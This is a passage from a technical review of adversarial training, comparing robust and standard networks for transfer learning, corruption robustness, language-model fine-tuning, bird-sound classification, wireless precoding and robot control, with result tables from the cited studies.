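| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01 | 92.54 | 94.85 | 95.67 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87 | 85.16 | 86.54 | 87.92 |
| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
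| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |

With frozen features, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on every dataset, though by less than a quarter of a point on three. On CIFAR-10, they cut the error rate from 18.7% to 4.5%. Retraining the whole network shrank most of these gains. On Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets, the two kinds of network then differed by no more than 0.2 points.

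Robust networks also made slightly better starting points for object detection (drawing boxes around objects) and instance segmentation (marking each object's pixels). Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, a post by the same team, gives the scores as average precision out of 100. Detection rose from 52.80 to 53.87 on the PASCAL VOC images and from 39.61 to 40.13 on the larger COCO set. Segmentation on COCO rose from 36.98 to 37.23. For VOC, the team compared the best of twelve robust networks with a single standard one, so some of that gain may come from having more networks to choose from.

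### How much depends on choosing the radius

The same problem affects the classification results. Each standard score is the best of four networks, and each robust score is the best of many more. The separate seeds guard against a lucky trial, but the comparison still applies only if someone has tried every radius on the new task.

Salman and colleagues also published the results for each radius. The next table shows fixed-feature accuracy for ResNet-50 alone. For the last two columns, they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it again before use.

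| Dataset | Standard | Radius 0.1 | Radius 3 | Standard, shrunk images | Radius 3, shrunk images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37.3 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 28.6 |
| Birdsnap | 48.4 | 49.2 | 37.1 | 13.9 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 85.4 | 94.8 | 79.6 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9 | 65.6 | 79.4 | 58.0 | 79.5 |
| Caltech-101 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 56.6 | 78.9 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 75.4 | 42.7 | 59.8 |
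| Cars | 44.5 | 46.2 | 40.3 | 13.2 | 24.2 |
| DTD | 68.1 | 68.2 | 59.6 | 41.3 | 43.8 |
| Flowers | 91.3 | 91.3 | 86.5 | 66.7 | 78.3 |
| Food | 65.5 | 65.0 | 58.9 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 91.1 | 82.5 | 54.0 | 69.4 |
| SUN397 | 54.7 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 23.6 | 33.9 |

A radius of 3 gives the best result on both CIFAR datasets but makes ResNet-50 worse than its standard counterpart on nine of the twelve datasets. A radius of 0.1 is a safer default. With it, ResNet-50 does better than the standard model on eight datasets and loses at most 1.2 points on the others, but misses most of the improvement on CIFAR. Outside CIFAR, even the best radius for each dataset improves ResNet-50 by between two and five points on Aircraft, Caltech-101, Cars and DTD, and by less than a point or not at all on the other six.

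The claim that robust models transfer better holds when the robust model is well chosen. Choosing one takes little computing, because the team released its networks and a user only has to refit the last layer a few times. But the user also needs enough labelled data to tell the candidates apart, and people often turn to transfer learning because they have little of it.

### How strong was the standard baseline?

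In the per-radius results, the widest network had the best robust score on every dataset. The standard version of that network did surprisingly poorly with frozen features, scoring 79.8% on CIFAR-10, while the version trained with a radius of 0.01 scored 89.9%. A perturbation that small, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than a hundredth of a pixel level. The two versions also had almost the same ImageNet accuracy. None of the other three architectures improved by more than 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 at that radius.

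Such a jump is hard to attribute to robustness, because an unusually poor standard training run would produce the same pattern, and repeating only the transfer step would not reveal it. This possibility also weakens another claim by Salman and colleagues, that robust networks keep improving with width while standard ones level off. On CIFAR-100, the fixed-feature accuracy of robust networks trained at radius 1 rises with width from 77.1% to 78.1% to 78.7%. The accuracy of standard networks rises from 57.9% to 60.1% and then falls to 57.7%, but the last figure comes from the network that may have trained poorly.

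Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*. They froze ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s and refitted the last layer on CIFAR-10. The standard network scored 90.5% and the robust one 88.3%. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, attribute the difference in results to the attack used in training, since the earlier robust network was trained against l-infinity perturbations. But Salman and colleagues also tested l-infinity training, and at a similar radius their ResNet-50 scored 93.4%, far above their standard one.

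The two studies differ more on the standard networks than on the robust ones. With the same architecture, source and target, the standard network reached 79.6% in one study and 90.5% in the other. The teams prepared the small images differently, which may explain part of the gap. If a standard ResNet-50 can reach 90.5%, the benefit of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is closer to four points than fifteen.

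### Accuracy and robustness as separate influences

Salman and colleagues propose that ImageNet accuracy and robustness both help transfer, and that they conflict only because adversarial training raises robustness while lowering accuracy. To test whether accuracy helps when robustness is held fixed, they trained six more architectures at a perturbation radius of 3 and fully retrained each on new tasks. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among these networks, compared with 79% among the standard versions. Across the seven datasets they report, ImageNet accuracy predicted transfer accuracy better among the robust networks on three and worse on four. Accuracy therefore still matters when robustness is fixed, but not always more than it does among standard networks.

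Testing the second half requires two networks with equal ImageNet accuracy and different robustness. The published results include a near match, a robust DenseNet-161 with 66.1% accuracy on ImageNet and a standard MobileNet-v2 with 65.3%. The DenseNet transferred better on six of the seven datasets, but it is also a much larger network, and its size alone could explain the result. Compared with its own standard version, the robust DenseNet transferred better only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

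### Why image resolution matters

To explain why the best radius varies, Salman and colleagues imagine two classes that differ in a single pixel, by d. A network trained to ignore every change smaller than the radius ε will miss the difference if d is less than ε. Tasks that depend on fine detail, such as telling bird species apart, should therefore need a small radius.

Scaling a CIFAR image from 32 to 224 pixels on each side turns every original pixel into a block of about 49. This makes the difference between two images about seven times larger in the l2 norm, so a perturbation within a radius of 3 can hide much less of it.

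The shrinking test supports this account. With every dataset shrunk to CIFAR's resolution, the radius-3 network beat the standard one on all twelve. On Pets, it went from 8 points behind to 15 points ahead.

The single-pixel example explains why a large radius can hurt, but not why a robust network would do better than a standard one on coarse images. The reversal on Pets comes mostly from the standard network, which lost 37 points when the images were shrunk, while the robust network lost 13. Enlarged images are blurry, and standard networks may depend more on the fine detail that blurring removes. Salman and colleagues call resolution a crude proxy for detail and do not treat the test as conclusive.

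Utrera and colleagues found a similar advantage after removing detail from Caltech-101. With the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, a robust network scored 83.7% and a standard one 79.1%. With the highest spatial frequencies filtered out, the scores were 85.3% and 80.7%. Ignoring texture may not be enough by itself to produce this advantage, though. Salman and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in different artistic styles, which discourages reliance on texture. These networks transferred less well than adversarially trained ones on every dataset in the comparison.

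### Distance from the source task

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, explain the same pattern differently, proposing that robust features help more the further the new task is from the original one. They kept the radius at 3 for all their ImageNet networks, so their results don't depend on picking a radius for each task.

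With frozen features, the robust ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, against 50.5% for the standard network. It also did better on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. It did worse on birds (35.9% against 53.6%), cars, flowers, indoor scenes and dogs (the dog images come from ImageNet). The gap between the networks correlated with a measure of the distance between datasets.

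In that list, the robust network wins only on small images and loses only on full-size photographs, so these results can't separate the effect of distance from that of resolution. A second set of experiments separates them better because its source, CIFAR-100, also has small images. The robust network scored 70.6% on SVHN, compared with the standard network's 55.6%, but on CIFAR-10, the most similar target, it scored 74.5% to the standard network's 80.2%. Distance therefore seems to matter even when resolution hardly changes.

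Terzi and colleagues connect this to Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's features respond to small changes in the input. For a perturbation of length ε, the largest change in the distribution of features z, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\lambda_1$$

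Here λ₁ is the network's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. Adversarial training reduces λ₁, while training with random noise of the same size penalises only the average sensitivity over all directions. Noise training can therefore leave a network almost unchanged if it is very sensitive in a few directions and insensitive in the rest.

Lower sensitivity means that the classifier uses less information about each image. Terzi and colleagues also found that the weights of a ResNet-18 contained less information about the training set as the radius grew. They argue that such a network transfers better because it is less tied to its source data. Images can still be reconstructed from robust features, which seems to conflict with the classifier using less information. They explain this by distinguishing the information that the features contain from the part that the classifier can use.

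The argument explains why robust features might be more stable, but not why they should be useful. A feature that takes the same value for every image has no Fisher information and is worthless for any task. To explain usefulness, the theory would need an account of which information adversarial training keeps.

Utrera and colleagues trained some ImageNet networks with Gaussian noise and others with adversarial perturbations, limiting both to an l2 length of 3. Noise improved transfer over standard training, and adversarial perturbations improved it considerably more. Training with 20-step attacks improved transfer only slightly more than training with one-step attacks, so much of the benefit may be available with less computation.

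Standard networks may also be able to match this advantage with more retraining. When Terzi and colleagues retrained the whole CIFAR-100 network on SVHN, a set of house-number images, the robust and standard versions scored 96.63% and 96.60%. Retraining only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations, was enough to reduce the gap from 15 points to 0.2. The standard network apparently already has most of the features it needs to recognise house numbers, once its activations are adjusted to the new images.

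### Small datasets and short training

Adversarial training would be most useful when the new task has little data. Utrera and colleagues studied this with 14,400 fine-tuned networks. They started from one standard and three robust ResNet-50s, retrained the last layer and up to nine of the blocks before it, and used between 100 and 25,600 images from each of six datasets.

The network adversarially trained with an l2 radius of 3 beat the standard one on all six datasets, and its lead was largest when training images were scarce. It gained most on SVHN and handwritten Japanese characters, the two datasets least like ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with 3,200 training images, its lead was about five points. The robust network was already ahead after 11 passes through the data. Utrera and colleagues describe this as faster learning, but the network also finished ahead, so its early lead is only partly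 evidence of speed.

All six datasets contain small images that the team enlarged, conditions that favour robust networks at this radius. The experiments do not show whether a robust network would help someone with 200 full-size photographs of birds.

The findings of Salman and colleagues and of Utrera and colleagues both fit an ordering in which detailed photographs need the smallest radius and the largest still works for simple shapes. Salman and colleagues compared CIFAR mainly with detailed photographs and found that it needed a larger radius than most of the other datasets. Utrera and colleagues compared it with digits, characters and clothing, and found that the smaller of two l-infinity radii worked better for CIFAR.

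Utrera and colleagues also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training image contributed to a particular prediction. For the robust network, the most influential image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the standard network. This suggests that the robust network groups images more by class, although it doesn't show that the grouping causes better transfer.

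### What happens to robustness after transfer

Shafahi and colleagues found that some resistance to attacks transfers along with the features if the features stay frozen. Their robust ImageNet network, refitted to CIFAR-10 on ordinary images, classified 22.7% of images correctly under a 20-step attack, while the standard network had almost no resistance. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself gave 53.1%, but it takes more computation and data. With very few images per class, the frozen features did better than adversarial training, both with and without an attack.

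Retraining more of the network on ordinary images soon destroys this resistance. To preserve it, Shafahi and colleagues added a penalty for moving the last hidden layer's activations away from those of the original robust network. In a transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a very weak penalty gave 89.1% accuracy on clean images and 0.6% under attack. A stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack to 17.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 79.4%.

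Results on resistance to ordinary image damage are less encouraging. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) fully retrained four of the ResNet-50s that Salman's team released, with radii from 0.1 to 5, for object detection and for labelling every pixel in a scene. They then applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and measured what share of its clean score each network lost.

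On ImageNet, the network with radius 0.1 was the most robust to corruption. After retraining, the same network lost the largest share of its score to corruption on every new task. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training does not help corruption robustness transfer. The larger-radius networks lost smaller shares, but they also had lower clean scores, which can make a network look more robust than it is. For example, a network that falls from 40 to 24 loses 40% of its score, while one that falls from 35 to 22 loses 37%, even though the second network is worse on both clean and corrupted images.

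Architecture made more difference in their other experiments. A small Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, had only ordinary training, but after full retraining it lost a smaller share of its detection and segmentation scores than convolutional networks trained to withstand corruption. Yamada and Otani left adversarially trained Swin Transformers to future work. All the adversarially trained networks in these comparisons are convolutional and learned from labelled images, so their results may not apply to vision transformers, networks trained without labels, or large models trained on images and text.

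## Paired training experiments on clean, corrupted and shifted data

Adversarial training may also help a network with its original task, either on ordinary images or on images changed by noise, blur or a new setting. In early experiments, however, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and usually on those from ImageNet.

### AdvProp and separate normalisation statistics

Xie, Tan and colleagues attributed these losses to batch normalisation in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). A batch-normalisation layer subtracts each feature's average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. Clean and adversarial images produce different averages, so the statistics of a mixed batch fit neither.

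Their method, AdvProp, gives each kind of image its own normalisation layers and shares all the other weights:

1. Draw a batch of clean images.
2. Attack them with PGD, running the network with an auxiliary set of normalisation layers.
3. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main normalisation layers, and the loss on the adversarial images with the auxiliary ones.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.
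5. After training, discard the auxiliary layers.

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B7. The table compares three ways of training B7. Both adversarial versions used five attack steps and changed each pixel by up to about 4 levels out of 255.

| Test data | Standard | Mixed batches, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
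|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy (%) | 37.7 | 40.4 | 44.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 21.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 |
| ImageNet-C, corruption error (lower is better) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that classifiers often mislabel, and Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs repainted to remove their original textures. Corruption error compares a network's error rates with those of AlexNet, an older network that scores 100 by definition.

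Most of the gain on ordinary ImageNet images did not depend on separate normalisation. The separate layers mattered more on the other three test sets and for small networks, and most for ResNets, an older family of networks. ResNets lost 1.4 to 3.2 points on ImageNet when trained on mixed batches with shared normalisation, but gained 0.4 to 0.8 with AdvProp's separate layers.

Xie and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell in earlier studies because they used smaller networks and attacks that changed pixels by up to 16 levels. But the ResNets were trained with the same weak attack as the EfficientNets and still lost accuracy without separate normalisation, so the architecture matters too.

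For their main ImageNet results, the team trained each EfficientNet at four attack strengths and reported the best result. Picking the best strength matters for B0, the smallest network, whose accuracy was 77.3% with standard training, 77.6% with the weakest attack and 77.1% with the strongest. B7 beat its standard version at every strength, so picking the best one can't explain its improvement.

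### What remains at equal training cost

AdvProp needs far more computation than standard training. With K attack steps, each image requires K passes through the network to build the attack, one to train on the adversarial image and one to train on the clean image. Training with five steps therefore takes about seven times as much computation.

*Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on ResNet-50 and then fixed the training budget, first by cutting the number of passes through the dataset from 105 to 15 or 35, and then by redesigning the method.

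| Training method | Relative cost | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 76.2 | 36.3 | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five attack steps | 7 | 77.0 | 42.3 | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, five attack steps, shortened | 1 | 66.8 | 31.7 | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, one attack step | 3 | 77.5 | 39.5 | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, one attack step, shortened | 1 | 73.9 | 36.5 | 59.6 |
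| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5 | 38.2 | 56.4 |

Simply shortening AdvProp training makes it worse than standard training on ImageNet. Fast AdvProp avoids this by attacking only a fifth of the images, with a single step. To build an attack, it passes a randomly perturbed image through the network and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. In the same pass, it computes the gradient with respect to the weights, which it also uses to train the network.

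With equal training compute, Fast AdvProp improved ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points, or about 150 of the 50,000 test images. It made no difference on the larger ResNet-101 and added 0.3 points on ResNet-152. It improved results on corrupted images more consistently, lowering corruption error by 2.1 to 3.0 points on all three networks. For ResNet-50, the reduction was about a third of what AdvProp achieved with seven times the training compute. In object detection, the score stayed at 35.8 on clean images and rose from 17.6 to 19.0 on corrupted ones.

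Some of this improvement may come from random noise. Fast AdvProp reuses a pass containing images with only random perturbations, so the network trains on these as well as on adversarial images. Mei and colleagues did not train a version with the random perturbations alone. They also did not give standard training seven times its usual budget, which would have been the fairest comparison for the original AdvProp.

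### The radius that suits corrupted images

AdvProp's results on ImageNet-C went against a common view that adversarial training does not help with image corruption. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) attributes that view largely to studies that used publicly released robust models without adjusting the perturbation radius, which had been chosen for resistance to attacks.

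Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks at many perturbation radii. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruptions and severity levels, standard training gave an accuracy of 74.6%. Adversarial training at an l-infinity radius of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but training at the usual radius of 8/255 gave only 73.8%. They attribute the drop to the loss of accuracy on clean images as the radius grows, which eventually lowers accuracy on corrupted images too.

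Models trained with the large radius can do better on corrupted images than a standard model. Kireev and colleagues note that Ford and colleagues reported this in 2019 for the CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues. Kireev's study and Ford's used different architectures and training settings.

The next table compares the best radius of each kind with standard training and with training on images half of which have added Gaussian noise. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

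| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Calibration error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 93.3 | 82.7 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, half Gaussian noise | 93.2 | 85.0 | 9.1 |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 86.6 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet-100, l-infinity | 86.5 | 47.7 | 12.4 |
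| ImageNet-100, l2 | 86.3 | 48.4 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-100, half Gaussian noise | 83.8 | 55.2 | 6.1 |

The gain was large on CIFAR-10-C but less than one point on ImageNet-100-C. Yi and colleagues had reported a 21-point gain on the full ImageNet-C, but their standard network scored only 15.0%. That weak baseline may explain some of the larger gain, although the two tests also differ in their number of classes.

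Kireev and colleagues chose the radii on the corruptions they used for testing. They report that choosing them on a separate set of corruptions gave the same results. The best radius varied by corruption. For l2 training on CIFAR-10, it was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, with 0.1 best on average. Performance on fog and contrast got worse at every radius they tried, which matches what Yi and colleagues found.

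The improvement barely extended to other kinds of shift. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the l2 network and the standard one both scored 33.2%. The l2 network scored slightly lower on ImageNet-A (5.5% against 5.9%) and slightly higher on Stylized-ImageNet (17.7% against 16.6%). These results cover only the classes in ImageNet-100. AdvProp's much larger gains on ImageNet-A came from bigger networks and a different training method, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

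### Calibration

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Kireev and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence and averaged the gap within each group. If a model is 90% confident about a group of images and gets 75% of them right, the gap is 15 points.

On CIFAR-10-C, the calibration error fell steadily as the radius grew. Calibration error can fall without the model becoming more useful. For example, with ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated but useless. At a radius of 1/255, accuracy also improved, so the gain in calibration there was real.

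Temperature rescaling gives much of the calibration benefit of adversarial training with less computation. It divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant, chosen using clean images. This reduced the standard model's calibration error on corrupted images from 16.6% to 11.3%, nearly as low as the 10.8% that l-infinity training achieved without rescaling. L-infinity training with rescaling lowered the error to 6.7%, and l2 training with rescaling lowered it to 5.8%. On ImageNet-100-C, however, l-infinity training made calibration worse.

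### Random noise as a rival

On both datasets, adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images gave higher accuracy on corrupted images than adversarial training did. Noise also takes almost no computation to generate, while even a one-step attack roughly doubles the training computation.

Comparing Gaussian noise training with l2 adversarial training is not quite fair, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions and closely resembles two others. Kireev and colleagues therefore give the noise results only as an illustration. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training leads l2 training by 1.6 points on average, which could come entirely from an eight-point lead on the three noise corruptions. On ImageNet-100-C, the average lead is 6.8 points, and the lead on those three would have to be 34 points if there were no difference on the other twelve. Familiarity with noise seems unlikely to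 explain a lead that large, although noise training also lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points.

Noise works much less well when added to every training image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was then 80.5%, below both kinds of adversarial training, because random noise in many dimensions has an almost constant length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with a standard deviation σ has an l2 length close to σ√3072, or about 2.8 for σ = 0.05. The network therefore trains on images about 2.8 away from the originals and on almost none that are closer.

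The network trained on noisy images had its lowest loss at almost exactly the noise level used in training, and higher loss on both noisier and cleaner images. Kireev and colleagues call this σ-overfitting. Leaving half of each batch clean largely fixed the problem on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, the network trained this way still had a higher loss at an intermediate noise level than at stronger ones.

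Adversarial training did not show this problem. Its best l2 radius on CIFAR-10 was only 0.1, far smaller than the noise and also smaller than the corruptions, which move an image by between 0.4 and 13 on average. On CIFAR-10-C, training inside a small norm ball can evidently prepare a network for at least some changes far outside it, despite the objection that it can't. Kireev and colleagues suggest that pushing the nearest decision boundary away from an image also tends to push the boundary away in other directions.

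Utrera and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations improved transfer learning more than Gaussian noise did, but they limited both to the same length. Kireev and colleagues tuned the two lengths separately, and the best noise on CIFAR-10 was about 55 times longer than the best adversarial perturbation. Adversarial perturbations may well help more than noise of the same length, but training can use longer noise.

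Other forms of data augmentation did even better. AugMix, which blends several randomly edited copies of an image, reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C, and 88.6% with a penalty for inconsistent predictions. The team's own method, a form of latent adversarial training, perturbs hidden layers as well as pixels. It reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C by itself. Combining it with AugMix raised the best AugMix result from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on ImageNet-100-C. For corrupted images, adversarial training looks more useful as an addition to good augmentation than as a substitute for it.

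### Perturbed embeddings in language models

In language models, researchers have mostly used adversarial training as a regulariser, the role it also has in linear regression. Much of this work builds on virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues described in detail in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). Ordinary adversarial training needs labelled examples, but the virtual version looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction:

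$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

Training adds this quantity to the usual loss as a penalty. Suppose a model gives an unlabelled film review an 80% chance of being positive, and a small change to the word embeddings lowers this to 55%. The penalty pushes the two predictions closer together and doesn't require a label, so the model can learn from unlabelled data. However, Xie and colleagues point out that the approach needs a very large amount of unlabelled data when used on images.

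Three methods brought these ideas to pre-trained language models:

- FreeLB (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes several attack steps on the embeddings of labelled examples. It collects the gradient for the weights at every step and then updates the weights once.
- SMART (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses a penalty like the one above during fine-tuning, together with a second penalty that stops the model from changing too much in one update.
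- ALUM (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar penalty during pre-training as well as fine-tuning.

FreeLB raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. For the larger and better-trained RoBERTa-large, the score rose only from 88.5 to 88.8. Further pre-training with ALUM improved RoBERTa, whereas further pre-training without an adversary did not.

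*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) penalises changes in the model's predictions, as earlier adversarial methods did, but uses random noise instead of adversarial perturbations. Its method matched or exceeded the performance of those earlier methods and ran much faster. If random directions work as well as adversarial ones, the benefit probably comes from making predictions smoother, and searching for the worst direction adds little.

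NEFTune (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) later applied random noise to chat models also, adding it to the embeddings during instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. On AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers, the score of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 rose from 29.8% to 64.7%. The noise also made answers longer, and such judges tend to favour long answers, so the figure probably exaggerates the improvement.

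The adversarial results come from models that are small by current standards and mostly classified inputs into a few categories. They are weak evidence about current language models, which are trained on far more text and usually generate text as their answers. The gain was also smaller for RoBERTa than for BERT, which is another reason for caution.

### Bird sounds

Image corruptions are synthetic, and a researcher can tune a method to them. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on a shift that arises in practice. They trained models on recordings people had made of individual birds, then tested them on recordings from microphones left in the field, which pick up wind, background noise and several species at once.

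The models classify spectrograms, images that show how a sound's frequencies change over time. One was a standard convolutional network, ConvNeXt. The other, AudioProtoPNet, has the same core but classifies a sound by comparing it with learned examples of each species. Each adversarial update worked as follows:

1. Perturb the spectrogram with a one-step l-infinity attack.
2. Perturb the network's weights slightly, in a direction that raises the loss.
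3. At the perturbed weights, add the ordinary loss to a penalty for any difference between the predictions for the clean and perturbed spectrograms.
4. Use the gradient of this total to update the original weights.

The team chose a perturbation radius of 0.1, in standardised units, using recordings from one nature reserve, then tested the models on seven other collections. They scored each model on how well it ranked clips with a given species above clips without it, averaged over species, with 1 as a perfect score. With adversarial training, the mean score rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. A second version, whose attack was designed to change the network's embeddings instead of its predictions, reached 0.39 for ConvNeXt and 0.41 for AudioProtoPNet.

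The largest improvement was on noisy recordings from the Amazon basin, where AudioProtoPNet's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Some results were worse when measured by the share of clips in which the model's top prediction was correct. For ConvNeXt, that share fell from 61% to 53% on recordings from the High Sierra Nevada.

Heinrich and colleagues also report that the gains tended to be larger where the training and test recordings differed more. The rank correlation was 0.75 for the attack on embeddings and 0.43 for the attack on predictions. Neither reaches the roughly 0.79 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with only seven collections.

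It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the perturbed spectrograms. On the recordings used to choose the radius, ConvNeXt scored 0.47 with standard training, 0.53 with adversarial training at a radius of 0.001, and 0.56 at a radius of 0.1. Two thirds of the gain therefore appeared when the perturbation was almost negligible, which suggests that the weight perturbation or another part of the procedure was responsible for much of it. Heinrich and colleagues did not test these parts separately.

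They also did not test random noise of the same size in place of the attack. But they trained all their models, including the standard ones, with background recordings and artificial noise mixed into some of the sounds, so the improvement came on top of ordinary noise augmentation.

### Wireless networks

Liu and Yang (2025) had to change the adversary's objective in *Adversarial Training: Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Learning Wireless Resource Allocation*. Their networks learn precoding, which determines how a transmitter with many antennas directs signals to its users. The input describes the radio channels, which change as people and objects move. The networks have no correct answers to learn from, so training directly minimises a loss, such as the negative of the total data rate.

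An ordinary adversary would raise this cost by making the channels weaker. But a weak channel has a low data rate under any method, so training on it may teach the network nothing. Liu and Yang's adversary instead maximises the gap between the network's cost and the lowest cost possible on the same channel:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; F\big(x+\delta,\,f(x+\delta)\big)-F\big(x+\delta,\,f^*(x+\delta)\big)$$

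Here F is the loss, f is the network and f* is the unknown best policy. Suppose the network's loss is 10 on one channel, where the best possible is 9.8, and 6 on another, where the best possible is 4. An ordinary adversary would choose the first channel because its loss is higher. The new adversary chooses the second because the network can improve by up to 2 there, compared with 0.2 on the first.

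The best policy is unknown, but the attack needs only the gradient of that policy's cost, which the envelope theorem from optimisation theory gives without a formula for the policy. Liu and Yang first train the network normally, so that its output reasonably approximates the best solution on the original channels. Each round of the attack then starts from the previous round's adversarial example. The steps stay small, but the total perturbation can grow well beyond ε, so the network trains on channels further from the original data than a single small norm ball would allow.

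In simulations, the method improved performance on unfamiliar types of channel by roughly 5 to 20%, even when the training data came from only one type. This result still needs testing on measured channels. With T attack rounds, training takes about T + 1 times as much computation.

### Robot learning

The clearest negative result comes from robotics. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues argued from theory and experiments that adversarial training causes characteristic errors in neural controllers. Some are brief, some persist, and some appear only under particular conditions. These errors can matter more than a small drop in average accuracy would suggest, because each action a robot takes affects the situation it faces next.

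Lechner, Amini and colleagues returned to this tradeoff in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), testing whether newer training methods had eliminated it in autonomous driving, mobile-robot navigation and gesture recognition. The newer methods somewhat reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy, but that loss was still about ten times the gain in robustness.

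## Measurements of robust models already released

Paired experiments need new training runs, which limits how many models a team can compare. Researchers can compare many more by downloading adversarially trained networks that other teams have released and measuring properties those teams did not train for.

Released models differ in several ways at once, so if one does better than another on blurred images, the cause may be its training radius, architecture, extra training data or higher clean accuracy. Most developers also trained at the radius of a standard attack, which is larger than the radii that Kireev and colleagues found best for corrupted images.

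In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) evaluated more than 120 models with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, and made over 80 of them available for download. They then measured other properties of these models, mostly in CIFAR-10 networks built to resist l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 or l2 perturbations of up to 0.5.

### Corrupted and naturally shifted images

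Croce and colleagues tested accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, on the newly collected test set CIFAR-10.1, and on CINIC-10, whose images come from a different source. Networks that resisted attacks better were usually more accurate on all three. But they were often more accurate on the original test images too, so the correlation does not show that resistance to attacks helped. The team reports a clear gain over standard training only on CIFAR-10-C, especially for networks trained against l2 perturbations.

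The next table gives accuracy in per cent for five networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. Gowal and colleagues trained the four robust ones, all with the same architecture.

| Training | Extra data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 94.8 | 73.5 |
| L-infinity | No | 85.3 | 76.4 |
| L-infinity | Yes | 91.1 | 81.8 |
| l2 | No | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| l2 | Yes | 94.7 | 87.7 |

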